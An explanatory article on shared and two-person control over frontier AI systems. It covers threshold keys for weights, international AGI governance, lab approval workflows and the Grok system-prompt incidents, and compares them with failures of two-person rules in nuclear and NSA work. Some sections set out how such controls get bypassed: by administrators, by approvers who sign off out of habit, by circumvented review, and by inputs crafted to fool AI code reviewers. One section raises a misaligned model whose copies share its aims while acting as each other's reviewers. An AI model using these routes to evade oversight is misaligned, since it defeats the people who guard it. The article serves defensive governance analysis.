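# Multi-party authorization and threshold control over frontier AI systems

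## What shared control of a frontier AI system is meant to do

Joint control of an AI system means that a specified act on the system needs the consent of more than one party. The parties, or keyholders, may be people inside one company, several companies, or states. A threshold rule sets how many must agree. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n keyholders can authorize the act, and a smaller group cannot. Nuclear forces already use a lock of this kind, the permissive action link, which keeps a weapon unusable until several authorized people help unlock it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a precedent for a similar lock on the computers that train AI. Proposals for joint control concern frontier systems, the most capable models of their time.

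### Three acts: train, deploy, redirect

A trained model consists of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, using thousands of specialized chips to process vast amounts of data and adjust the weights until the outputs improve. The most capable systems take months to train and use a large fraction of a company's computing power while they do, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on narrower material, which changes how a finished model behaves and typically needs far less computation than the original run. Inference is using the model to compute an output from an input. Deployment means making the model available to users or putting it inside a product, often as many copies at once, with ordinary software controlling who may use it and how.

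Joint control can apply to training a new system, deploying it, or redirecting it. Redirecting a system means changing what it does or whom it serves after deployment, through new instructions, fine-tuning or new access rights.

The three acts differ greatly in how easy they are to guard. A large training run needs a data centre full of chips, which inspectors can find and count. Weights are files that can be copied without using up the original, and anyone with a full copy and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Redirecting may take only a new instruction from someone with the right account, so a rule that requires several signatures for training alone would leave the easiest act under one person's control.

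### Keys, vetoes, inspection and advice

Writers on AI oversight use the word "control" for several different powers. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the developer goes ahead without the other party's consent.

If the other party holds a technically necessary key and withholds it, the chips do not start or the weights stay unreadable. Sastry and colleagues sketch such a scheme for training, in which modified chips would begin processing only after every party had cryptographically signed the workload. They call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it.

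If the other party holds a legal veto, the developer can still run the machines against its wishes, but doing so breaks a law or a contract. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* offers an example in which only developers who submit to oversight would be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a contractual version. An outside supervisor placed in each laboratory could halt a training run above a stated amount of computation, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the operation of autonomous agents outside their test environment. They want legislation to follow because a laboratory that faces a stop on years of work can withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work elsewhere. The holder of a veto may also fail to use it. They note that the Swiss financial supervisor had broad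 powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, yet never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

A right to inspect lets its holder see and report what a developer does, but not prevent it. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI promised the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that such evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. As far as they can see, no laboratory has yet described who outside the company could. A similar division appears in the technical research. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) separate access and verification (seeing into a system and checking claims about it) from security, which covers protection against unauthorized use or tampering, and they list "shared model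 governance" under security as an open problem.

A purely advisory seat is weaker still. The developer can ignore the adviser without breaking any rule, and the adviser may know only what the developer chooses to share.

One scheme can divide several of these powers in different proportions. The most concrete proposal for joint control by states is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The draft treaty names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Major decisions, including those on the system's basic goals,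 the release of weights and deployment, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States has 52 per cent of the votes, so it can block any of these decisions.

Under a separate rule for the weights, each founder would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders, six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. On paper, the United States could legally veto deployment, but it could neither decrypt the weights alone nor stop six other founders from doing so. Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States has. Forethought defends this as a concession needed to make the project feasible, since other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Those day-to-day decisions could still redirect the system a good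 deal. The two-thirds rule protects the fundamental aspects of the system's specification, but somebody would have to decide which changes count as fundamental.

### Theft, misuse and the seizure of power

The most modest argument for joint control is that it protects against insiders. An employee with access to the weights could copy them, and one who can change a deployed system could alter it for private ends. If either act requires a second person, the wrongdoer has to recruit or deceive someone. Sastry and colleagues see this benefit in the locks on nuclear weapons, which they say leave less room for error and malice and give a clearer record of who decided.

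The case for shared control is more mixed when the threat is an outside thief. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the American research institute RAND that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Splitting the weights among separately guarded holders would force a thief to break in several times. But each added party is also another target, and Forethought lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of an international project. Keyholders must also learn enough about a training run to judge it, and they can leak what they learn. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true and reveal nothing else, might reduce this problem, but they consider the idea a subject for research.

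A more ambitious aim is to stop a company or a state from using AI to seize power. Anyone trying to overthrow a constitutional order has ordinarily needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom refuse. An AI system that does their work and obeys one person removes that obstacle, and requiring outside consent would partly restore it. Forethought applies this argument to states. It opposes letting any single country control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) because it fears a world dictatorship. It gives two reasons to trust a coalition of democracies more than one democracy. First, each member demands checks because it fears that the others will disempower it. Second, few democratic leaders want authoritarian rule, so the median leader of a group is a safer choice than a leader picked at random. The second reason holds only if the leaders decide separately,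 because a group in which one leader can make the others comply is no safer than that leader.

Splitting control also gives enormous power to every party with a veto over a major technical advance. Sastry and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and add that well-meant vetoes have blocked useful projects before. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early research agenda that lists "shareable execution control" among its directions, raises two further problems: stakeholders might shut down their parts of a shared system so often that it is no longer worth sharing, and once a society depends on the system, a malicious party with the power to switch it off could use that power as a threat. This second danger is much smaller with a veto over an act that has not yet happened than with a switch on something already in use.

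### Making a promise credible

The third reason for joint control is less familiar and starts from a disagreement about what goals to give the first transformative AI systems, those powerful enough to reshape the world. Because no answer is generally accepted, some people want the first systems to have modest aims: to follow instructions, accept correction, and perhaps help keep others from building something dangerous. Humanity could then take more time to settle the hard questions of value. The problem is that somebody would control the systems in the meantime.

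1. The builders give their system a modest aim and promise to leave the lasting questions to a later and wider decision.
2. A system that does as it is told serves whoever gives the instructions, so the builders hold great power while everyone waits.
3. When the time comes, they may prefer to keep that power or to impose their own values, and by then nobody can compel them to do otherwise.
4. Outsiders can see this in advance. They have reason to discount the promise, and perhaps to race, steal or sabotage.
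5. Suppose instead that nobody can redirect the system without the consent of several independent parties. The builders may still come to want to break their word, but they cannot do it alone.
6. Outsiders then have a reason to accept the delay that does not rest on the builders' good character.

The material for steps 2 to 4 comes largely from informal debate. In the discussion under *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, a post about the goals that designers might give an AI, one reply describes a builder whose obedient AI works as planned and who gains a lot of power and does very bad things with it. Another participant expects armed forces to be confident in their own values and uninterested in any settlement that compromises those values to accommodate other people's. The same participant thinks that people who felt left out of such a settlement might rush to build a rival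 system or sabotage the first. These are conjectures, but step 3 holds even if they are unlikely, because a promise backed only by goodwill is hard to rely on when the stakes are this high.

Step 5 has a fairly exact counterpart in Forethought's plan. The split weights are meant to guard against defection by the United States, for instance if it took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres for the same reason. The draft treaty also contains a deferred promise, since it sets up only an interim arrangement, with a definitive one to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Without the split weights and the switches, the other founders would have little but American goodwill to rely on when negotiating the definitive arrangement.

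For the argument to go through, three things must be true.

Shared control requires that no one can use the system without the required keys. If the builder keeps a readable copy of the weights or can bypass the lock, the other holders have at best a legal veto, and a party that has just acquired overwhelming power is unlikely to fear a lawsuit. The engineering needed to enforce this is less developed than the argument for it, and Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

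The holders must be independent, because a second signature adds nothing if the builder can dictate it. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a test from NASA, which has safety-critical software checked by a team that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. They would also ask who can dismiss the supervisor. States can fail such a test too. In Forethought's proposal, the founding countries include close intelligence partners of the United States, and half the data centres would be on American soil. Forethought responds that the other countries should form a coalition before they negotiate, and that several of them control essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain. That gives them leverage before the system exists, but it is harder to say how much they would have afterwards.

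Shared control also requires that no builder can make or obtain an equivalent system elsewhere, since that builder wouldn't need the keys. Under Forethought's proposal, members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. Such a ban depends on detecting violations, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that training spread across many small, individually permitted clusters could escape limits on large ones.

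Even if all three conditions held, joint control would not ensure a long enough delay. Cederborg and Chi argue in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that a limited first AI, even one that shut down every rival project, might leave too little time to study the question of goals, because pressure to move on could build up inside the group that controls it. They also doubt that AI assistants could make up for the lost time, since building helpful enough assistants might already fix some of the goals by accident. A commenter who favours modest aims asks how long the "wary peace" of an international coalition with mutual inspections would hold, and guesses that a pause of something like ten years may be feasible. Keys can stop one member from ending the pause alone, but they can't stop enough members from agreeing to end it.

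### Those who hold no key

Enough members might also agree to something worse than acting hastily. Joint control protects the keyholders from one another, but it doesn't protect anyone else. Six governments with the power to unlock a system could divide its benefits among themselves, or settle the postponed questions of value to suit themselves. Similarly, one objection to an AI that follows majority preference is that a solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else, even if it barely cared about the matter.

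Forethought concedes much of this objection. It calls its founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. It replies that a scheme can include wider membership from the start. Other states and large companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the equity, although only countries would vote. A further 10 per cent would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, half split equally and half by population. Those countries would also get cheap, restricted access to the models and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought's motive is practical as well as moral, since countries that gain from the arrangement have less reason to steal the model weights or join an AI race.

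These provisions spread money and votes more widely than control. The founders hold 67 per cent of the equity, just over two-thirds, so if they vote as a bloc they can carry any major decision against all the other members. They also keep the parts of the weights and access to the shutdown switches. A country outside the nine would therefore be relying on a promise that the nine could jointly break, and the split keys were meant to free the founders themselves from relying on that kind of promise. Giving newcomers keys as well as shares would answer the objection more fully, but it would mean more holders to guard and more consents to collect, and the founders would have to agree to it.

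## Two-person approval inside AI companies

In the simplest form of joint control, the two people who must agree work for the same company. An employee who wants to do something sensitive, such as reading a model's weights or changing a product's instructions, must first get a colleague's approval. Security engineers call this two-party authorization, dual authorization or the two-person rule. Armed forces and intelligence agencies used it long before AI companies did, with mixed results. Unlike most schemes for sharing control of AI, it is already in use.

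### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic needs to read the weights of an unreleased model to find out why it crashes on some machines. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the steps she would follow. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections against theft and misuse that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. She proves her identity with a physical security key and gives a reason for the request. A second person must approve the request when she makes it. The system then grants access for a limited period and withdraws it automatically.

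In these systems, an approved engineer usually receives a temporary credential, which the storage software checks before it releases a file. Ideally the credential covers one person, one set of files and a few hours, so that it is useless to anyone who steals it after it expires. The software also records the request, the reason, the approver and every file the engineer opens, so investigators can later compare her request with what she did.

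To change a product's instructions, an engineer edits a file and signs the edit cryptographically, which ties it to her account. A colleague then compares the old and new text and approves the change. The release software should refuse any version that lacks a matching approval. The approval has to apply only to the exact text the colleague reviewed, since otherwise it would also cover whatever the engineer added afterwards. Anthropic requires signed edits, and extra reviews for some changes, in the code repositories that hold its weights and security infrastructure.

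A colleague who approves an edit has seen everything that will change, but one who approves access to weights has seen only a stated purpose. The engineer then works alone until the permission expires. Limits on how fast data can leave the system restrict what she can take out, but a second person would have to stay and watch to control what she does during that time.

### What the standards and company policies require

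*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual yardstick for this kind of security. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts to define five security levels, each corresponding to a stronger attacker. Level 3 addresses insiders and capable outside hacking groups. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state agencies, and level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

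To protect against insiders at level 3, RAND relies heavily on reducing the number of people with authorized access to the weights and on hardening the interfaces they use. At level 5, it adds supervised access for everyone at the place where the weights are stored. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease this conflict. Researchers who can run their experiments through a restricted interface don't need to ask for the raw weights, so approvers have fewer requests to judge.

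*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns level 5 into specific rules. The preliminary draft, published in spring 2026, comes from a task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The rules are designed to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The draft takes its basic rule on dual authorization from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, which lets each organization decide which actions need two approvals. Thiergart and colleagues keep that discretion but ask companies to concentrate on operations involving "covered models", which the company itself has designated as needing level 5 protection, and on the cryptographic keys that protect those models. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the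 two people must be a custodian, someone with the highest of five internal clearances. The company can enforce the rule with an approval workflow like the one above or by splitting secret knowledge between the two people. Because approval alone leaves a gap, a separate rule requires two authorized people to be present at all times in areas that give access to protected information, and anyone without the top clearance needs an escort.

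Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization particularly important because private employers cannot vet staff as thoroughly as the threat requires. A practical weakness is that the company decides which models and acts the rule covers. The rule plainly covers reading weights, but it covers rewriting a chatbot's instructions only if the company has listed that act.

It is harder to say how common two-person approval is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organization METR, compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It lists weight security among their shared elements and defines it as measures to keep unauthorized actors away from the weights. A company could meet that definition and still let an authorized employee act alone. Anthropic says it adopted two-party authorization from other security-conscious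 organizations, and it requires outside partners that host its models to have their own access approvals and multi-party code review.

Two-person approval suits model weights because they are files that software can lock. It is less suited to protecting the know-how that improves AI systems, which is the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Employees can remember how something works without anyone's approval, and an outsider can pick up some of this know-how from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

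### How one person can still get through

Anthropic claims only that its system makes an attacker who takes over any one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. The standard the company was meeting in 2025 covered "basic" insiders, who have no standing access to the systems that process weights and cannot request temporary access. It excluded all other insiders. The engineer in the example can request temporary access, so Anthropic did not claim to be secure against her, though the second approval would still hinder her if she were dishonest.

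Any approval system also needs a way to act when no approver is available. NIST advises organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization when safety requires an immediate response, and a company may well need to take a misbehaving model offline in the middle of the night. The safest emergency power lets one person shut systems down but not unlock the model's weights, because a wrongful shutdown is usually easier to undo than the theft of a copy. An override that also unlocks the weights would give one person the access that the second approval is meant to prevent. Exceptions also tend to remain in place after the emergencies that justified them. In 2025 Anthropic was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and the same is probably true of most large organizations.

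An administrator of the approval software who can appoint approvers, issue credentials directly or edit the log can act alone, even if everyone else needs a second person's approval. A company can require two people for changes to the approval system and put a different team in charge of the log, but whoever runs the underlying servers may still be able to bypass both. At its higher security levels, RAND recommends that companies stop relying on software for critical protections. At level 4, hardware protects the monitoring logs, and at level 5, companies keep no backup method for recovering lost keys, because it would let someone in without the key.

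A more ordinary failure is approving requests out of habit. Nearly every request is legitimate, so a reviewer who approves all of them is nearly always right, and refusing a colleague is awkward and delays work. Two engineers who approve each other's requests every day may soon stop reading them. NIST suggests rotating approval duty to make collusion harder, and rotation should also help with habit. But rotation works best with a large pool of approvers, whereas RAND advises keeping the number of people with access small, and the dozen or so people responsible for a company's weights would soon know one another very well.

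These controls are much weaker when the order comes from the top of the company. A chief executive who wants the weights copied can tell one employee to make the request and another to approve it, and can dismiss them if they refuse. They might still refuse, and an order to two people is harder to keep secret than an order to one. RAND's level 4 includes a security team with the authority to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want, and vetting of investors and others in positions of influence. These measures would help against a manager in a hurry, but much less against an owner who can replace the head of security. Two-person approval protects a company from its employees, so outsiders who fear what the company itself might do need a keyholder it cannot dismiss.

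### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how easily one person can redirect a system already in public use. Both involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation.

In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said the next day that someone had modified the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May and had circumvented the company's review process for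 prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

If xAI's account is right, the employee in February never sought a second opinion, and whoever was responsible in May bypassed an existing review process. A written rule was therefore not enough, and the release software would have had to reject any prompt that lacked an approval. But xAI did not name the person, and outsiders have had to rely on the company's account of who did and did not authorize the change.

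Publishing the prompts is a different remedy because it lets people outside the company notice a change. Users noticed both changes quickly because the effects were crude, but a subtler instruction might have lasted much longer. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and they can't learn from it how the model was fine-tuned. Neither incident involved weight theft, so a company could guard its weights to RAND's highest level and still let one employee decide how the model responds to the public.

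### What outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence that these approval systems work comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic reports several security certifications, some of which required audits. For one of them, SOC 2 Type 2, auditors test whether the controls a company has described operated over a period of months. Anthropic also reports that outside auditors examined its early design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. This scrutiny is better than none, but it doesn't show the public how often staff use an override or how carefully approvers read what they approve. To find that out, an auditor would need the logs, a count of refusals and exceptions, and permission to submit test requests that a careful reviewer should reject.

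There is also no agreed way to do such audits. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than twenty industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and their systems seventh among the field's most important needs. Several of the team disclose that they work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits. They therefore have an interest in the result, but the ranking came from the people they consulted, and the need seems real. Even the level 5 draft relies on self-certification. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could inspect approval logs if their remit allows it.

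### When AI writes and reviews the code

In code review, one person normally reads code that another person wrote. But Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026.

When a model writes 80 per cent of the code, it produces four lines for every line a person writes. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as before, their colleagues would have five times as much code to review, and would have to spend five times as long on it or give each line less attention. Engineers probably write less by hand now, so the real increase may be smaller. Still, a model can produce a plausible change faster than a careful reader can check it, which adds to the pressure to approve changes out of habit.

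If an engineer asks Claude for a change, reads the result and approves it, the record may show an author and a reviewer even though only one person took part. For the rule to ensure that two people are involved, someone other than the person who instructed the model has to approve the change.

Companies also use models as reviewers. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review of minor updates to already approved changes. This seems a reasonable place to start, because a model can read every line without getting bored. Letting two copies of a model supply both required approvals would be much riskier.

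If two reviewers each miss a harmful change with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². Two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful changes would then both miss 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability rises to *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and with perfect correlation the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model have the same weights and therefore much the same blind spots. Different instructions and random variation in their outputs will sometimes make them disagree, but the correlation is likely to be high.

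An intelligent attacker can make this worse by choosing what the reviewers see. Thiergart and colleagues warn of code with inputs designed to compromise the language models that review it, and they consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. An input that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive another. For encryption between sites, the draft already requires two devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's product can't defeat both. Code review could similarly use models from different developers, although models that learned from much of the same text may share some weaknesses. Whoever can edit a reviewing model's instructions can also influence what it approves, so the problem of the administrator arises here too.

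Review by copies of the same model is weakest when the threat is the model itself, because if it has acquired aims its developer did not intend, the copies presumably have them too. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct insider threat but leave specific defences against it to later versions of the standard.

A more promising approach is to reduce the amount of code that needs a human signature. Under the level 5 draft, models may write and run research experiments without full human review, but only in confined environments without direct access to the protected weights. The weights stay in separate, isolated networks that run only tested, cryptographically signed code and where nobody may write code interactively. Human reviewers can then concentrate on the code that handles the weights. That body of code may not stay small, because training, fine-tuning and inference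 all take place inside the isolated networks. Every improvement a model made to the training code would need review before entering those networks, and if models came to make most of these improvements, reviewers would face the same volume of code there.

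## How two-person rules failed in military and intelligence work

Investigators and reporters have made public some of the failures of two-person rules in the US military and intelligence agencies. The best-documented involve missile crews, airmen who move nuclear weapons, and the people who look after secret codes and servers.

### What the rule requires

In the US nuclear forces, two authorized people must be present whenever anyone comes near a weapon or the equipment that controls it. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, describes them as looking over each other's shoulders. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which requires advance approval for access to weights.

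Two officers work a 24-hour shift in an underground launch control centre for the Minuteman, America's land-based nuclear missile. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the crew first enables the missile with a code, and then both officers take part in a "launch vote". A launch normally also needs a vote from a second crew in another centre.

In the United States, the same principle is called two-person integrity when it applies to top-secret cryptographic keys. Nobody may be alone with the keys, so they are kept in a safe with two locks, and no one person can open both.

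### Missile crews who slept

Two officers on a 24-hour shift cannot watch each other while one of them sleeps. Blair says that crews slept on duty for years in breach of the rule, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it. In 1977 Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, officially allowed the naps. It wanted to save money by employing fewer crew members, who would be on duty more often and need the rest. To replace part of the check that the second officer had provided, it removed the code for the missiles' electronic lock from the launch centres, so that a crew could enable its missiles only after receiving the code with a launch order.

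One of the two officers in a nuclear missile launch centre could nap, but both had to be awake whenever the blast door was open, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*. The door protects the launch codes from intruders. In April 2013, an officer at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota opened the door for a cook delivering meals while the other officer slept. A month later, an officer at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana left the door there open for a maintenance team while a colleague slept, according to Space Daily's *US officers left blast door open at nuclear missile posts*. Associated Press' *Air Force Officers Trusted With Nuke Launch Keys Left Blast Door Open* revealed the violations that October, and the Air Force confirmed them. All four officers received administrative punishments. An intruder would have had to pass several other safeguards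 before reaching either door, but the Air Force called the cases "clear-cut violations" of its safety rules, Time reported.

In an earlier case at Minot, in July 2008, three members of a missile crew fell asleep above ground while responsible for a container of launch code devices. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force found that the container had stayed locked and that nobody outside the crew knew the combinations, so it concluded that no secrets had leaked. It barred all three from missile duty, reprimanded them and docked their pay for two months. Six other officers, including two squadron commanders, received disciplinary letters, the magazine reported. Having a third custodian did not help, presumably because all three were tired at the same time.

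### The disputed code of eight zeros

Blair's best-known claim is that before 1977 the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. If so, the lock would not have stopped a crew that wanted to launch without orders. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about press reports of the claim, the Air Force answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

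Blair replied in 2015 with passages from a 1973 technical manual that appear to support him, and accused the Air Force of misleading Congress by describing the later equipment as if it had always been there. The dispute over the digits remains open, but where the code was kept matters more. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's own declassified history, which says the 1977 change removed the code from the launch centre to end the centre's "independent launch capability". By that account, a crew before 1977 already had the code it needed, whatever the digits were, and the main protection against an unauthorized launch was that several officers would have had to take part.

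According to one unconfirmed claim, a single officer could turn both launch keys in a centre alone. One centre's vote would not normally have been enough for a launch, but the claim raises the question of whether any two-person device detects two people or only two actions.

### Four missed checks at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and nobody involved knew they were on board. The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's scientific advisory panel, traced the causes in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

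The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. Each pylon held six missiles, and the bomber was to carry two pylons. Before the flight, staff at Minot replaced one of the planned pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry date. They changed the movement plan, but the documents crews used each day still listed the original two pylons, one of which had not had its warheads removed.

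A cruise missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without, so the procedure required checks by the crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew that towed the missiles away, the crew chief who accepted them at the aircraft, and the aircrew. None of them followed it. An officer on the bomber inspected only one pylon, which happened to be the one without warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The warheads then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew there did its check and found them.

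This failure was in a series of checks, and the Defense Science Board does not present it as a breach of the two-person rule. Several people were present at most stages, but that did not help because none of them looked inside the right missiles.

The Board recommended that the wing commander approve every movement out of the storage area, that crews sign for missiles by serial number at each handover, and that nuclear and non-nuclear missiles no longer share a building. The Air Force issued new handling instructions and in October 2008 announced a single command for its nuclear bombers and missiles. By then its civilian head and its most senior general had both resigned over this and other incidents, according to The Black Vault's *Bent Spear*.

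### The NSA's rule after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked many files about the agency's surveillance programmes. General Keith Alexander, then its director, responded with a two-person rule. According to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018), the rule was meant to prevent anyone from reaching sensitive information without a colleague's approval, but the measure that auditors later examined covered entry to data centres and the rooms that house the agency's machines.

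Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether the NSA had closed the gaps that Snowden exploited. The inspector general's report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), was secret when it appeared that August. A redacted version came out in June 2017 after a freedom of information request, as Government Executive (2017) reported.

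The NSA had drawn up 40 security measures. Auditors chose the seven they thought most important for controlling privileged users, such as system administrators, and visited four sites. They found that the NSA had carried out two of the seven effectively, two partly and three ineffectively. Two-person access was one of the two carried out partly. The sites followed consistent procedures for authorizing people to enter the machine rooms, but the auditors saw unlocked server racks in the rooms at three of the four sites. The NSA also had no guidance on managing the keys.

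The audit's more damaging findings concern how the agency measured its own progress. In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had counted some partly completed measures as complete, and that staff sometimes wrote the internal report on a measure after declaring it finished. The agency could not show how many privileged users it had started with, because it no longer had the spreadsheet that listed them. The NSA answered that it had needed to act fast after the leak and that its progress was "a good news story". The inspector general accepted that the situation had been urgent but thought the agency should still have had a plan.

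In 2018 the NSA's inspector general listed two-person access among the important recommendations that the agency had not carried out. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) still said that data centres and equipment rooms had not properly implemented it, almost nine years after the leak. Even perfect implementation would have left a gap, because an administrator can do a great deal over the network without entering the server room.

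### Why the second person did not help

People often broke two-person rules because following them was inconvenient. Waking a colleague before opening the door to a cook is a nuisance, and skipping that step has no consequences on most nights. At Minot in 2007, the first check of the storage building should have taken about 45 minutes, and no other work was supposed to happen until it was finished. To save time, crews had gotten into the habit of hitching up the trailer during the check.

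Shortcuts like this turn into habits, and people forget they were ever shortcuts. Crews at the bomber bases had once marked pylons of harmless missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones. By 2007 the marking at Minot had shrunk to a single sheet of paper. Inspectors had not caught these changes, partly because an inspection might involve preparing only one aircraft. Burns (2013) reported in *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers* that the Air Force took 17 launch officers on the missile side of the base off duty after a poor inspection in 2013, and that their deputy commander complained of "rot" in an internal email.

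Collusion in these cases was mostly petty. According to the Associated Press, the officer who had been asleep at Malmstrom first lied about the open door, then confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged the lie. A two-person rule relies on each person's willingness to report the other, but people who spend long shifts together and would both face punishment have good reasons to keep quiet.

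In the same case, the person encouraging the lie was the senior member of the crew, and a deputy who depends on a commander's good opinion is a weak check on that commander. The two-person rule does not apply to the US president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains. The two officers in a launch centre guard against unauthorized launches but have no veto over a launch the president orders.

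Some controls existed mainly on paper. The NSA's two-person rule is the clearest case, but the instructions at Minot had a similar weakness. Under the checklists, crews had to "verify" what each missile carried, but some airmen did not think this meant they had to look.

### When failures share a cause

As with two code reviewers, if each person fails once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times.

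Now suppose that 10% of each person's failures have a cause that affects both people at once, such as a wrong work order or a shift that exhausts everybody. Those failures occur with probability 0.001, and they defeat both people every time. The remaining failures occur with probability 0.009 for each person and coincide only by chance. The joint rate is therefore

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081,

or roughly once in 925. A fairly small overlap has made joint failure almost eleven times as common, and more than nine in ten joint failures now come from the shared cause.

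Adding a third person who is exposed to the same causes barely helps. The joint rate becomes 0.001 + 0.009³, or about once in 999. With only two people, halving the shared causes to 5% of each person's failures lowers the rate to 0.0005 + 0.0095², or about once in 1,700. An organization with money for one improvement should usually spend it on making the two people more independent, for instance by giving them different managers, shifts and sources of information.

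The crews at Minot shared work documents, loose habits and a belief that the missiles were harmless, so once one group had missed the warheads, the others were quite likely to miss them too. Treating such checks as independent can badly understate the risk that they all fail. For four checks that each fail once in 100 times, it gives a combined failure rate of one in 100 million.

The figure of one in 100 is an illustration, and the recorded cases are not enough to calculate a real rate. The blast door violations come closest. The Air Force had 450 Minuteman missiles in 2013, according to Business Insider's *The Door Between Terrorists And Secret Launch Codes Reportedly Left Ajar*, and each crew was responsible for ten. That makes 45 launch centres and about 16,400 crew shifts a year, so two known violations would be about one in 8,200 shifts. The true rate could be far higher, because officials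 familiar with the missile force said such violations had happened undetected many more times, in the report carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The number of shifts is also not quite the right comparison. A better estimate would require knowing how often somebody needed the door open while a colleague slept, and how often the crew did the right thing.

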